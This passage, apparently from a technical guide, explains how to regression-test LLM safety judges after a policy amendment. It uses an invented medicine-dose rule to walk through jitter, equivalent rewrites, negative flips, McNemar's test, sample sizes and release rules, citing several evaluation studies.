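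U also depends on the mix of cases. Three of the five rewrites were equivalent, and two thirds of the ASSEBench cases in the 200-case sample were clear. If verdict changes were randomly distributed, U would be about 3/5 × 2/3 = 40%, which is higher than GPT-5.6-sol's 31%. For GPT-5.4-mini, only half of the ASSEBench cases were clear, so the same calculation gives 30%. This difference may account for part of GPT-5.4-mini's score of 0.70, the best of the five. The paper also reports the separate figures, which are more useful than the score.

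The main experiment used one short policy in English, and Weng and colleagues caution that its results can't be generalized to policies with hundreds of clauses. When they tried a second policy, the judges' ranking changed. GPT-5.4-mini's excess flip rate over the equivalent rewrites rose from 1.1% to 6.1%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 3.6% to 0.5%. Claude's jitter rose from 0.7% to 7.6%, and in Ayyagari's study the same model's jitter was 0.13%. A team therefore has to measure its judge's jitter with its own policy and cases rather than rely on a published figure.

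### A run with three conditions

The company with the medicine rule can adapt this method to its amendment. It runs the suite under three prompts, three times each, which are the 9,000 calls budgeted earlier:

1. The old prompt, exactly as it was.
2. The old policy, rewritten to look as much like the new one as possible.
3. The amended policy.

Version 2 adds a sentence that exempts doses within the range printed in the leaflet, so the second prompt, a rewrite of version 1, should add a sentence of similar length in the same place: "This includes doses within the range printed in the medicine's official patient leaflet." Version 1 already banned those doses, so the meaning stays the same, but the prompt now mentions leaflets and ranges, as version 2 does. If version 2 also turns the rules into bullet points, the rewrite should too. Two or three experts should confirm that the rewrite is equivalent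 to version 1, and the six points Weng and colleagues used make a good checklist.

| Comparison | What differs | Changed verdicts among the 900 expected-stable cases |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt with itself | Nothing | 36 (4%) |
| Old prompt with the rewrite | Wording and layout | 45 (5%) |
| Old prompt with the amended policy | Wording, layout and meaning | 63 (7%) |

This count excludes the 60 expected-flip cases, whose verdicts should change, and the 40 contested cases. Each number is an average over pairs of single runs, with three pairs for the old prompt compared with itself and nine for each of the other comparisons.

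Subtracting jitter from the flip rate under a rewrite is fair only if both are measured by comparing single runs with single runs. Weng and colleagues measured jitter this way, but they appear to have compared each verdict under a rewrite with the majority verdict of the three repeats, which is steadier than a single run. If a judge returns "violation" on a case 90% of the time, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, but a single run disagrees with a majority of three only 12% of the time. This mismatch could push the excess flip rate of a harmless rewrite below zero, where several of GPT-5.6-sol's rates were, and could hide a small real effect.

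The team should also mix the three prompts in the same run instead of running them on different days, because jitter can change over time. Gemini's jitter rose from 1.1% to 4.8% between Weng and colleagues' earlier and later rounds of data. A team that compared new verdicts with the old jitter figure would have blamed its latest edit for the difference.

### Where the 63 changes are

As a first estimate, subtracting the rates attributes about 36 of the 63 changed verdicts to jitter, another 9 to wording and the remaining 18 to the amendment's meaning. These totals are weak evidence because chance alone typically moves the difference between two counts of this size by 9 or 10. The wording effect may not exist, and even the 18 could be due to chance.

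The location of the changes is much more informative:

| Group | Cases | Changed on a repeat | Changed under version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 150 | 6 (4%) | 33 (22%) |
| Remote | 750 | 30 (4%) | 30 (4%) |

Among the remote cases, such as the threats, version 2 changed no more verdicts than a repeat did. Among the near cases it changed 33, while jitter would explain about 6 and rarely more than 11. Even if all 9 extra changes under the rewrite were near cases, 18 would remain after subtracting those 9 and the 6 from jitter. The real changes are therefore near the amended rule, and the team can start by reading those 33 cases. The expert labels determine whether each changed verdict is now right or wrong.

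The team needs the jitter for each group separately, because judges' verdicts vary most on borderline cases, and near cases are often borderline. If all 36 verdict changes on the repeat run had been in near cases, 33 changes under version 2 would not be unusual.

The 33 changes may also have a single cause. Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic Flakiness*, found that 75% of flaky tests belonged to clusters of tests that tended to fail together, with an average of 13.5 tests per cluster. Similarly, a judge that accepts any number printed in the leaflet, including the one in the overdose warning, could get dozens of near cases wrong at once. The estimates of chance above treat the cases as independent, so they somewhat understate the uncertainty.

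*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Rerunning the same cases reduces only prediction noise. If the experts had written 150 different near cases, the rate might not have been 22%.

Using the same cases under every prompt makes it much easier to tell real changes from chance. Wang gives the example of a programming test with 164 questions. If two models' results are treated as separate samples, their scores have to differ by about 11 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Comparing the results question by question and averaging over repeated runs lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

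### Why subtraction is only approximate

Subtracting jitter works well for cases on which the old verdict was steady and badly for the others. Take one case, and let p be the probability that the judge returns "violation" under the old policy and q the probability under the new one. Two runs of the old policy disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). An old and a new run disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The difference is the excess flip rate for that case:

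excess = (q − p)(1 − 2p)

Suppose the judge always called the 80 mg reply a violation under version 1 and does so half the time under version 2. Then p is 1, q is 0.5 and the excess is 50%, which equals the size of the change. But if the judge called the reply a violation half the time under version 1, p is 0.5 and the excess is zero whatever q is, even if the judge allows the reply every time under version 2. If p is 0.6 and q is 1, the excess is −8%, because the edit has made the judge more consistent.

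High jitter in a judge can therefore hide real changes. To find them, the team should also compare how often each case got each verdict. A move from three violations in three runs to none is strong evidence of a real change, but a move from two to one is hardly any evidence. The team can run doubtful cases more times. Running the 33 changed near cases ten more times under each of the old and new policies takes 660 calls, which cost less than $4 at the lower price assumed earlier. The team should count only the new runs, because it picked these cases for their changed verdicts, and some of those verdicts changed by chance.

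Subtracting the effect of the wording is even less exact. The rewrite is one of many ways to phrase version 1, and another might have changed 40 verdicts or 55. The new wording may also affect the judge differently when the meaning changes too. Testing a second rewrite would show how much the result depends on the phrasing. It would take 3,000 more calls, which would cost about $16.50.

### Fixed versions, temperature and majority votes

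Using a dated model version prevents silent updates, but it doesn't eliminate jitter, the changes in verdicts from one run to the next. Ayyagari's judges showed jitter even though each one's model version stayed constant. The amount of jitter also differs between versions. On the same benchmark, two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on 5.2% of verdicts, and two runs of Sonnet 4.6 disagreed on 3.6%. Dated versions can also become unavailable. The cloud platform withdrew an older Gemini Pro that Ayyagari had planned to test.

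A low temperature makes a larger difference. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. However, a low temperature hides how close a decision was. Suppose a judge that answers in one word gives "violation" a probability of 55%. At temperature 1, it returns that verdict in 55% of runs. At temperature 0, it does so nearly every time, so the case looks as settled as one at 99%, although a slight rewording might change the verdict. The suite should use the same temperature as the live service.

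Taking a majority vote over several runs makes the judge's more common verdict on a case even more likely, whether that verdict is right or wrong. If the judge is right in 70% of runs, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, but if it is right in 30% of runs, the majority is right only 22% of the time. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran two older OpenAI models 50 times on each of 29 comparisons between answers of similar quality. On average, it took 11 votes for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. Those runs used temperature 1 and deliberately close comparisons, so most safety cases should need fewer votes.

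Wang notes that majority votes and lower temperatures change a model's average score, while averaging the scores of repeated runs does not. If the live service makes one call per reply, the team should average the scores of its three runs, because scoring majority votes would test a different judge from the one in use. If the service takes a vote, the suite should vote in the same way.

### Unreadable replies

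In Weng and colleagues' study, only Gemini 3 Flash gave replies from which the software couldn't extract a verdict. On the 245 cases where the researchers could measure jitter, 153 of its 735 replies under equivalent rewrites were unreadable. Excluding these replies gives the excess flip rate of 7.6%, while counting them all as changed verdicts gives 26.6%. A team should report both rates, because it would see only the lower one if it silently dropped unreadable replies.

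Many providers can force a model to fill in a fixed form with a field for the verdict. In Ayyagari's pilot, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies were unreadable without a fixed form, mostly because the model repeated itself until it hit the length limit, before giving a verdict. Setting the model's reasoning budget to the minimum probably made this worse. With a fixed form, at least 99.8% of verdicts were readable for every judge and benchmark.

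Weng and colleagues decided against forms because providers don't support them equally. For example, Gemini 3 Flash accepted the setting but returned ordinary prose. Ayyagari also cites evidence that a fixed format can change how a model reasons. The team should test a switch to forms separately from version 2.

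## Scoring the new judge and deciding whether to release it

The expert labels show which of the 63 changed verdicts are now wrong. In the running example, the invented company runs the same model once with version 1 of the medicine rule in its prompt ("the old judge") and once with version 2 ("the new judge"), then compares the two runs.

### Separate scores

| Group | Cases | Old judge correct | New judge correct | Broken | Repaired |
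|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-flip, by the new labels | 60 | 6 | 48 | – | – |
| Expected-stable, near | 150 | 132 | 105 | 30 | 3 |
| Expected-stable, remote | 750 | 696 | 696 | 15 | 15 |
| All expected-stable | 900 | 828 | 801 | 45 | 18 |

The first row shows whether the judge applies the amendment. The old judge marked 54 of the 60 expected-flip replies as violations, which was correct under version 1, so only six of its verdicts are correct under version 2. The new judge gets 48 right, or 80%.

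The other rows cover the cases that the amendment should not have affected. The new judge gets 801 of these 900 cases right, down from the old judge's 828. It broke 45 cases that the old judge had got right and repaired 18 that the old judge had got wrong. Breaks and repairs are equal in number among the remote cases, but there are ten breaks for every repair among the near cases.

The expected-flip score means little by itself, since a judge that answers "no violation" to everything would get all 60 right.

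The type of error matters too. Of the 30 broken near cases, 28 are violations that the judge now allows, such as the 80 mg reply, and two are false alarms. A combined score such as F1 can hide this difference. At Pinterest, Tian and colleagues compared several judges with a single non-expert reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Pro with one of their prompts had an F1 score only half a point below the reviewer's, but the share of violations it caught was 22.5 percentage points higher and its false-alarm rate on harmless content was 47.7 points higher.

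The team should also list the results by clause and by severity, not combine them into one weighted total. If a severe miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, clearing ten harmless replies can offset allowing a dangerous dose. For a similar reason, *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (Ren and Ahn, 2026), which presents a method for checking AI agents in service, reports the method's components side by side.

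The team leaves the 40 contested cases out of all these scores. Including them would put the new judge's overall accuracy between 84.9% and 88.9%, depending on whose labels the team used. The new judge's verdicts on these cases are still worth reporting separately. If it starts allowing every reply that recommends taking a whole day's dose at once, the policy's owner should know before the pharmacist answers.

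### Negative flips

Researchers who study model updates call a broken case a negative flip. The term comes from image recognition. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) defined the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. They trained the same network twice from different random starting points. Each version was right on 78.3% of images, but the two differed on 10.4% of all images. Replacing one with the other would therefore break about 5% of cases without changing the accuracy.

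Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, also found that updating a language model can raise its accuracy while breaking cases the old model got right, which are called negative flips. In one update, accuracy at recognising duplicate questions rose by 0.35 percentage points, while 2.82% of cases went from right to wrong. They first defined the ideal update as one with no negative flips, but this was too hard to guarantee in training, so they set a permitted maximum instead. A follow-up, *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022), found that up to three in ten of a new model's errors could be regressions. Researchers still measure negative flips, for example in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026).

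The new judge makes 99 errors on the 900 expected-stable cases. The old judge got 45 of those cases right, so the negative flip rate is 5%. This metric doesn't apply directly to the expected-flip cases, because the early work on it assumed that the right answer stays the same when the model changes.

### Pinterest's single score

After a policy change, Tian and colleagues score every judge against the new labels alone. They call this "sufficient to detect regressions", because a judge that has got worse on rules still in force will have a lower overall score. The example allows a test of that statement. These are the accuracy figures for the 960 uncontested cases:

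| Answer key | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2 labels for both | 834 (86.9%) | 849 (88.4%) |
| Each judge's own policy | 882 (91.9%) | 849 (88.4%) |

Measured against the new labels, the new judge was more accurate than the old one, even though it began to allow overdoses. It got 42 more expected-flip cases right and 27 fewer expected-stable cases right, so the total rose by 15. The total would have fallen only if the net loss on stable cases had been greater than 42.

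Scoring each judge against its own policy gives a warning, because the number of correct verdicts falls by 33. But the total doesn't show that six of the 33 are expected-flip cases and 27 are expected-stable. A judge that got all 828 stable cases right but only 21 of the flip cases would also score 849. That judge would hardly be applying the amendment, whereas the company's judge applies it too widely, so the two need opposite repairs.

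Pinterest's statement is true in the narrow sense that the net loss on the stable cases lowered the new judge's score. Without that loss, the judge would have scored 876, or about 91%. But nobody can calculate that figure without first separating the stable cases from the others.

Still, there is a good case for the single answer key. The live service enforces the current policy, and blocking a harmless reply is just as bad for the user if last month's judge would have blocked it too. A single key also puts human reviewers and every model on the same scale, including a new model with no earlier verdicts to compare.

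Pinterest also looks beyond accuracy. Its nine measures include the share of violations missed, which would help here. Suppose that, against the version 2 labels, the old judge misses 35 violations and raises 91 false alarms, while the new judge misses 62 and raises 49. Anyone tracking missed violations would notice the increase. But it is visible only because version 2 loosens the rule, which reduces false alarms, while most of the new errors are missed violations. If the 27 newly misjudged cases had instead been false alarms on answers about side effects, they would have been hidden by the 42 false alarms that the amendment removed, because the total would still have fallen.

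So the single score works when few labels change relative to the size of the loss the team wants to detect. It works best for an equivalent rewrite or a new judge model, where no labels change and any fall in the total is a real loss. It is least reliable for large amendments. In the test by Lu and colleagues, a fifth of the labels changed, so a judge could gain up to 20 percentage points by adapting and lose nearly as much elsewhere without the total falling. The statement is therefore wrong as a general rule. Pinterest could fix the problem with almost no extra work, because its dual labels already identify the expected-flip cases.

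### McNemar's test

The loss of 27 expected-stable cases might be due to jitter. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks for this using only the cases where exactly one of the two judges is right. If the edit did no net harm, each of those 63 cases is as likely to be a repair as a break, like the toss of a coin. With b broken and c repaired cases, the test statistic is:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (45 − 18)² / 63 = 11.6

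Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a value of 11.6 or higher less than 0.1% of the time, so the company can treat the loss as real.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used a version of this test to check whether compressing a model to make it cheaper to run had reduced its accuracy. They first made changes that should have had no effect, such as running the model on different chips. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of its answers still changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and the test correctly did not flag these changes as a loss of accuracy. The number of changed results is a poor guide to whether accuracy has fallen. One compressed version changed 8.7% of the results and lost no accuracy, while another changed 9.0% and lost 0.8 percentage points, a drop that chance would produce about once in 60,000 tries.

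The company must leave the expected-flip cases out of this test. Suppose the new judge is also right on the six expected-flip cases that the old judge happened to get right under version 2. If the company tests all 960 cases against the new labels, the 42 gains on expected-flip cases count as repairs, bringing the totals to 60 repairs and 45 breaks. The statistic falls to 2.1, and the test finds no significant change.

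Even a test restricted to the expected-stable cases can miss damage in one part of the policy. In a milder failure, the new judge might break ten near cases and repair one, with the remote cases as before. The near and remote cases together would then have 25 breaks and 16 repairs, giving a statistic of 2.0, while the near cases alone would give 7.4. Kübler and colleagues find that pooling the cases works best when a loss is spread across tasks, while testing the worst task works best when only one is affected. They recommend running both tests.

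Testing 20 clauses separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, raises the chance of at least one false alarm to as much as 64%. The test on the worst task allows for this by simulating how bad the worst of 20 would look by chance.

When few verdicts change, the result of McNemar's test can depend on the version of the formula. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions over 9,595 scenarios. In one of their examples, a study of 21 children, seven changed one way and one changed the other. The plain formula gives a 3.4% probability that chance would produce a result at least that lopsided, and the exact calculation gives 7.0%. They recommend a compromise, the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the exact result observed and gives 3.9% here. They found that the exact version misses too many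 real differences, as does a common variant that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring. Their advice suits a safety team, for which missing a regression is usually worse than taking a second look at a good judge.

The test also assumes that the results are independent. The company ran each of the 900 cases three times, so the 2,700 results can't be treated as 2,700 separate cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas that group related results, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, warns that the correct margin of error can be more than three times the naive one. A simple remedy is to average the three runs of each case before comparing the judges.

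### How many cases a clause needs

The new judge got 48 of 60 expected-flip cases right, but a different 60 would have given a somewhat different score. The usual textbook margin of error is unreliable for so few cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that supposed 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The method fails completely when a model gets everything right, because it then gives a margin of zero. They recommend the Wilson interval, among others. For a share p of n cases, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

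(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 48 out of 60, this gives a range of about 68% to 88%, so the company can't tell from this run whether the judge applies the amendment two thirds of the time or nearly nine times in ten.

When a judge makes no errors at all, a shortcut called the rule of three applies. After n cases without a failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the judge gets 20 threats right out of 20, it could still be missing almost one in seven. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and turn it round to plan small medical trials. To show that a failure rate is below r, a trial needs this many patients without a single failure:

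n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r)

A team can use the same formula for cases. For a rate below 5%, it gives 59.

If the new judge repairs no cases in a clause, it has to break at least five before the test can detect that it has got worse on that clause. Four are not enough, because four coin tosses all come up heads 6% of the time, while five do so 3% of the time. In a clause with 20 cases, the judge therefore has to break a quarter of them before the test can raise an alarm.

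Kübler and colleagues' formula for the sensitivity of the test gives an approximate number of cases for larger clauses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss d when a share f of results changes between right and wrong, a team needs about 6.2 × f/d² cases. The lower half of this table assumes that f is the loss plus 4% jitter:

| What the team wants to establish | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Error rate below 10%, if the judge makes no errors | 29 |
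| Error rate below 5%, if the judge makes no errors | 59 |
| Error rate below 1%, if the judge makes no errors | 299 |
| A loss of 20 percentage points | About 40 |
| A loss of 10 points | About 90 |
| A loss of 5 points | About 220 |
| A loss of 2 points | About 930 |

Few companies can pay experts to label 930 cases for every clause. If the example suite had 20 clauses with 50 cases each, it would reliably detect only losses of about 16 points or more in a single clause. A reasonable target is 60 to 100 cases for each important clause, with more around a clause that is about to change. These numbers are valid only if the cases resemble a random sample of what the clause covers, so they don't apply to cases that experts wrote to be difficult.

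Kübler and colleagues suggest removing cases that are unlikely to change, because they take resources to run but add almost no information about a decline. On one benchmark, this removed almost half the questions. But the removed questions accounted for 14% of the changes caused by one form of compression and 11% of those caused by another. A safety team should keep the cases whose results rarely change, because if the judge allows a threat it has recognised in every run for a year, that is more alarming than ten changed verdicts on borderline doses.

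### Why a perfect run is the wrong demand

Judges can score low under a release rule that requires every verdict to be right, even though that rule looks safest. In OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-safeguard with several policies in one prompt, the larger model matched the golden set under every policy only 46.3% of the time, the smaller one 43.6% and OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner 52.2%.

These are not the models' error rates on a single policy. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies there were, but if there were ten and errors on each were independent, a model that was right 93% of the time on each would match all ten less than half the time.

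The same arithmetic applies to a suite. A judge that is right 99.9% of the time, far better than any in this example, would judge all 960 cases correctly only 38% of the time. A judge that is right 99% of the time would do so about once in 15,000 attempts. The company's old judge, which has been in service all along, would fail 78 cases. A team that required every case to pass would never release anything or, more likely, would start deleting the cases that fail.

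### Release rules

One workable approach is to require a perfect score only on a short list of rules and set lower pass rates for the rest. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes this for AI agents in companies. A safety rule passes only if all its cases succeed in every one of three to five runs, while other rules need only a set share of successes, such as 95%. For safety rules, it also counts as a failure if the grader can't reach a verdict. A team could treat a judge's unreadable replies the same way.

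Song uses an example about moderating product reviews, with made-up numbers like those in the medicine rule, to show why separate limits are needed. An edit to the prompt reduces needless referrals to human reviewers, and the overall score rises from 91.0% to 93.5%. But the agent now publishes three reviews that contain personal data, while the previous version published none. A rule based only on the overall score would have allowed the new version's release. Song reports seeing this pattern repeatedly in practice.

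Here are four rules that the company might set, with the new judge's results:

| Rule | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No broken case among 20 severe ones, in any of three runs | Allows the 80 mg reply in two runs | Fail |
| Remote cases: a loss of at most 2 percentage points | No net loss, and with 95% confidence no more than 1.2 points | Pass |
| Near cases: a loss of at most 5 points | A loss of 18 points | Fail |
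| At least 90% of expected-flip cases correct | 80%, and probably no more than 88% | Fail |

The severe list has to be short and contain only clear cases. With 20 cases and three runs each, a judge that is right 99.9% of the time on every case passes 94% of the time. A judge that is right 99% of the time passes only 55% of the time, and a longer list would fail it more often. A pass doesn't prove that the judge is safe, because 20 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%.

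The permitted loss is larger for near cases because the group is small, which makes its result less precise, and because some errors close to a new boundary may be acceptable for the sake of the amendment. The 90% minimum is the old judge's score on the same 60 cases, of which it got 54 right under the old rule. Asking the new judge to do as well under version 2 seems fair, although a team that knows its amendment is hard might accept less.

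The second rule requires evidence that the loss is small. Ren and Ahn instead ask for "no significant decline", apart from a few requirements that allow no failures. Their test is easier to apply, but it is also easier to pass with a small suite. With only four cases in a clause, no decline can ever be significant, so the judge always passes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), a method for certifying language models, assumes that the failure rate is above the limit and certifies the model only if the data make that unlikely. A safety team should prefer this approach for its important clauses, even though it needs more cases.

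When the judge model changes but the policy doesn't, the rule about expected-flip cases no longer applies, but the team needs to check the spread of verdicts as well as the average. Zhang and Yang distinguish three failures in judges that give scores. If the new judge is only stricter or more lenient throughout, the team can recalibrate it. If it ranks cases differently, adjusting the old scores won't help, and the team has to score the cases again. If it gives almost everything the same score, the team shouldn't use it.

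### Testing the rules and overriding them

The rules can also be wrong, so the team should test them before relying on them. The first check is to compare the old judge with itself, which should pass. Ren and Ahn ran an equivalent check on an agent's users, randomly splitting them into two groups 4,000 times. Their original test raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits. It treated every message as independent, although a few heavy users sent many of them. After they grouped messages by user and adjusted the thresholds, false alarms fell to 4.5%.

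The second check is to damage the judge on purpose. The company could delete the rule on threats from the policy and confirm that the release rules block the damaged judge. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes a similar test on software that handles support tickets. Removing key safety constraints from the prompt cut the share of replies that followed the policy by more than 90 percentage points on both datasets, and the software failed the release check each time. Such a large defect is easy to catch. Ren and Ahn planted defects of different sizes and found that their check could reliably detect a 3-point rise in failed replies, but missed increases of less than about 18 points in how often users repeated their requests.

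The company should write down its limits before anyone sees the new judge's results. Otherwise an engineer who has spent a week on the prompt will find reasons to accept 80%. Song applies the same principle to software that improves prompts automatically, which is never allowed to change the criteria it has to meet.

Someone must still be able to overrule the result. A broken severe case may turn out to be mislabeled, or the old judge may be doing so much harm that an imperfect replacement is better. The company should name one person to make that decision, preferably the policy's owner or a safety lead, and never the engineer who edited the prompt. That person records which rule failed, why the release went ahead and when the team will review it. Zhou notes that in regulated industries, regression suite results also help document why a company accepted an update or went back to the previous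 version.

There is little evidence yet on how well release checks work over time. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) followed more than 20 internal releases of one application over four weeks, and no version that passed its check had to be withdrawn later. Four weeks is short, and the result doesn't show how many good versions the check blocked.

The team has no grounds for an override in this example. The labels on the broken near cases are clear, the 80 mg reply is dangerous, and the old judge's main fault is that it blocks doses users can read on the leaflet. Version 1 stays in service while the team finds out why the new judge allows overdoses.

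## Repairing a judge that does not follow the amendment

The new judge in the running example has two opposite problems. It still blocks 12 of the 60 replies that version 2 allows, and it now allows 28 near cases that are still violations. A more lenient prompt would let more overdoses through, and a stricter one would block more leaflet doses. The team therefore needs to find the cause of each problem before editing the prompt.

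### Four patterns and how to confirm them

| Pattern | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Expected flips don't happen | The judge keeps to what it learned in training, or can't apply the new rule | A harmless rule with the same structure |
| Near cases flip too | The judge reads the new clause too broadly | Remove the detail that seems to mislead it |
| Remote cases flip | Wording, layout or jitter | The equivalent rewrite |
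| The judge's "errors" look right | Wrong labels | Blind relabelling |

When expected flips don't happen, the team can test the judge on a rule about something harmless, such as "A reply that states an oven temperature is a violation unless the temperature is within the range printed on the packet." If the judge applies this rule correctly, it can handle ranges and exceptions, so its training on medicines is probably the obstacle. If it gets the oven rule wrong too, the task is too hard for it or the wording is poor. The team can also run the expected-flip cases with no policy in the prompt. If the judge blocks the same replies as it does under version 2, it is probably ignoring the amendment.

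When near cases flip, the judge's explanations suggest a cause but don't prove it. If several cite the leaflet's overdose warning, the team can delete the warning and rerun those cases. If the verdicts go back to "violation", the warning was the cause.

For remote cases, the run with three conditions already contains the test. If the equivalent rewrite changes the same verdicts as the amendment, the cause is the wording or layout, and moving the exceptions back to their old place may be enough to fix it. If only the amendment changes them, the team can add its sentences one at a time to find which one changes the verdicts.

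Suspected label errors should be mixed with an equal number of cases the judge got right, then go back to an expert who hasn't seen the judge's verdicts. If experts recheck only the failures, corrections can only raise the judge's score.

### Judges that keep their own boundary

The most detailed evidence on missing flips comes from Alloula and colleagues. They call a judge steerable if its verdicts follow the policy in its prompt even where that policy differs from its training. They tested 13 judges, ten general-purpose models and three built for safety work. None of the large models is newer than December 2025.

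Their main dataset has 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Professional annotators recorded which of five subjects each prompt touched on, such as self-harm or sexual content, and whether its severity was high or low. Low severity meant neutral information. Under the base policy, only high-severity content was unsafe. With the subject and severity on record, the researchers could work out the correct answer under other policies too, and they wrote two:

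- Variant A makes any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe.
- Variant B makes any mention of the five subjects unsafe, even a question about where to find help with self-harm.

On average, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts under these variants (about 39 prompts), when they should have changed more than 15% (at least 117). Even if every change was correct, they missed about two thirds of the changes they should have made. Their true response may be weaker still, because the 5% includes any verdicts that changed through jitter.

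Removing the base policy from the prompt changed accuracy by at most about two percentage points. The judges' training was already consistent with that policy, so a good score under it is weak evidence that they were reading it.

Another test used a rule unrelated to safety, under which only mentions of ball sports are unsafe. Most judges scored above 95% on 240 texts about sports and school subjects, so they could follow an odd instruction. Two of the safety-specific judges, Llama Guard and Nemotron, did much worse.

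The researchers then applied the ball-sports rule to the multilingual prompts, some of which are truly harmful. None of the prompts mentions sport, so the correct answer was always "safe". Most judges did well here too, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, got between 15% and 45% wrong. This result is more relevant to a company that wants its judge to allow something the model learned to block.

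### Replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with numbers

If the word "unsafe" triggers what a judge learned in training, replacing the word might help. Alloula and colleagues rewrote the task as sorting prompts into categories 1 and 2, with the same boundaries and no mention of safety. Under the two variants, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as they had with the original wording, but still fewer than they should have.

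More changes help only if they are correct. The researchers also report balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on the two categories, on which guessing scores 50%. For variant A on the multilingual prompts, it rose from 57.5% to 68.1%. But when the judges assessed those prompts together with a model's replies under variant B, it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%. Across all the datasets, numbers gave higher accuracy in eight of ten comparisons.

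The labels may not account for all of the gains. The original prompt defined levels of severity and then classified high severity as unsafe. The numbered version listed, subject by subject, which content belonged in which category. A judge could have improved because the new text required one less step.

Steerability also varied between judges, with GPT-5.2 consistently among the most steerable and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the least. Judges that adapted well to one variant tended to adapt well to the other (correlations of 0.55 to 0.65), but accuracy under the base policy did not reliably predict steerability. A team that expects frequent amendments should therefore test candidate judges on an altered policy before choosing one.

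### The right direction and the right cases

These results can be reconciled with those of Weng and colleagues, whose judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts when a lenient policy replaced a strict one, nearly always from unsafe to safe. The two studies tested different kinds of policy change. The lenient policy required judges to lean towards "safe" on everything, while variant A required them to relax on one subject and tighten on another. A judge can follow a general instruction to be lenient and still miss a change to a specific rule.

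The direction in which verdicts change is also a weak test. In the running example, the judge changed its verdict from "violation" to "no violation" on 42 leaflet doses and on 28 replies that are still violations. A measure of direction would count all 70 changes as successes.

Weng and colleagues had the material for a better test in the strict and lenient human labels on their 200 cases for this experiment. An appendix splits the changed verdicts by whether these two labels differ. It doesn't check each verdict against the matching label, but the percentages are enough to work out the counts:

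| Judge | Changed where the human labels differ (50 cases) | Changed where they agree (150 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 35 (70%) | 88 (59%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17 (34%) | 47 (31%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39 (78%) | 102 (68%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25 (50%) | 45 (30%) |

If the judges had changed their verdicts only where people changed theirs, the percentages in the last column would be close to zero. For Claude, the two columns are almost equal, so it was hardly more likely to change a verdict where people changed theirs than where they didn't. Some changes in the last column may be legitimate, but the figures fit a judge that became more lenient in general better than one that learned where the new boundary is.

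Version 2 of the medicine rule is closer to variant A, because it loosens one rule and leaves the others unchanged. So the results of Alloula and colleagues are the better guide to what might go wrong with it.

### Relabelling precedents instead of editing the prompt

CaseLaw, the moderation system that Lu and colleagues built at Xiaohongshu, has no policy in a prompt at all. It decides each post by comparing it with earlier ones:

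1. A model called NoteCap turns the post into a short structured description, which includes its topic, its main claim and the original phrases that might break a rule.
2. A second model converts the description into an embedding, and the system finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 labelled precedents.
3. Each precedent votes for its own label, provided the new post is similar enough to it. How similar it must be differs from precedent to precedent.
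4. The label with the most votes wins. If no precedent is similar enough, the post goes to a person.

When the policy changes, moderators search the library for affected precedents by similarity and keyword and correct their labels, without changing either model.

The test used the 50,000 posts described earlier, a fifth of which changed label when the policy changed. The table shows each method's recall, averaged over the four risk levels. Recall is the share of posts at a given level that the method identifies correctly.

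| Method | Before | After | What it had to work with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 49.8% | 46.1% | The policy, but no examples |
| Llama Guard | 58.8% | 50.1% | Its own safety categories, matched to the four levels |
| Fixed examples | 64.9% | 53.8% | Similar precedents with their old labels |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.6% | 65.6% | Training on labelled posts, with policy information |
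| Class-RAG | 78.6% | 66.1% | A fine-tuned classifier with similar precedents |
| CaseLaw | 83.9% | 82.8% | Precedents with corrected labels |

CaseLaw lost about one point, while the next best method lost more than 12. But the comparison was uneven because the method with fixed examples kept its outdated labels by design. Lu and colleagues also don't say whether the fine-tuned model or Class-RAG received the revised labels.

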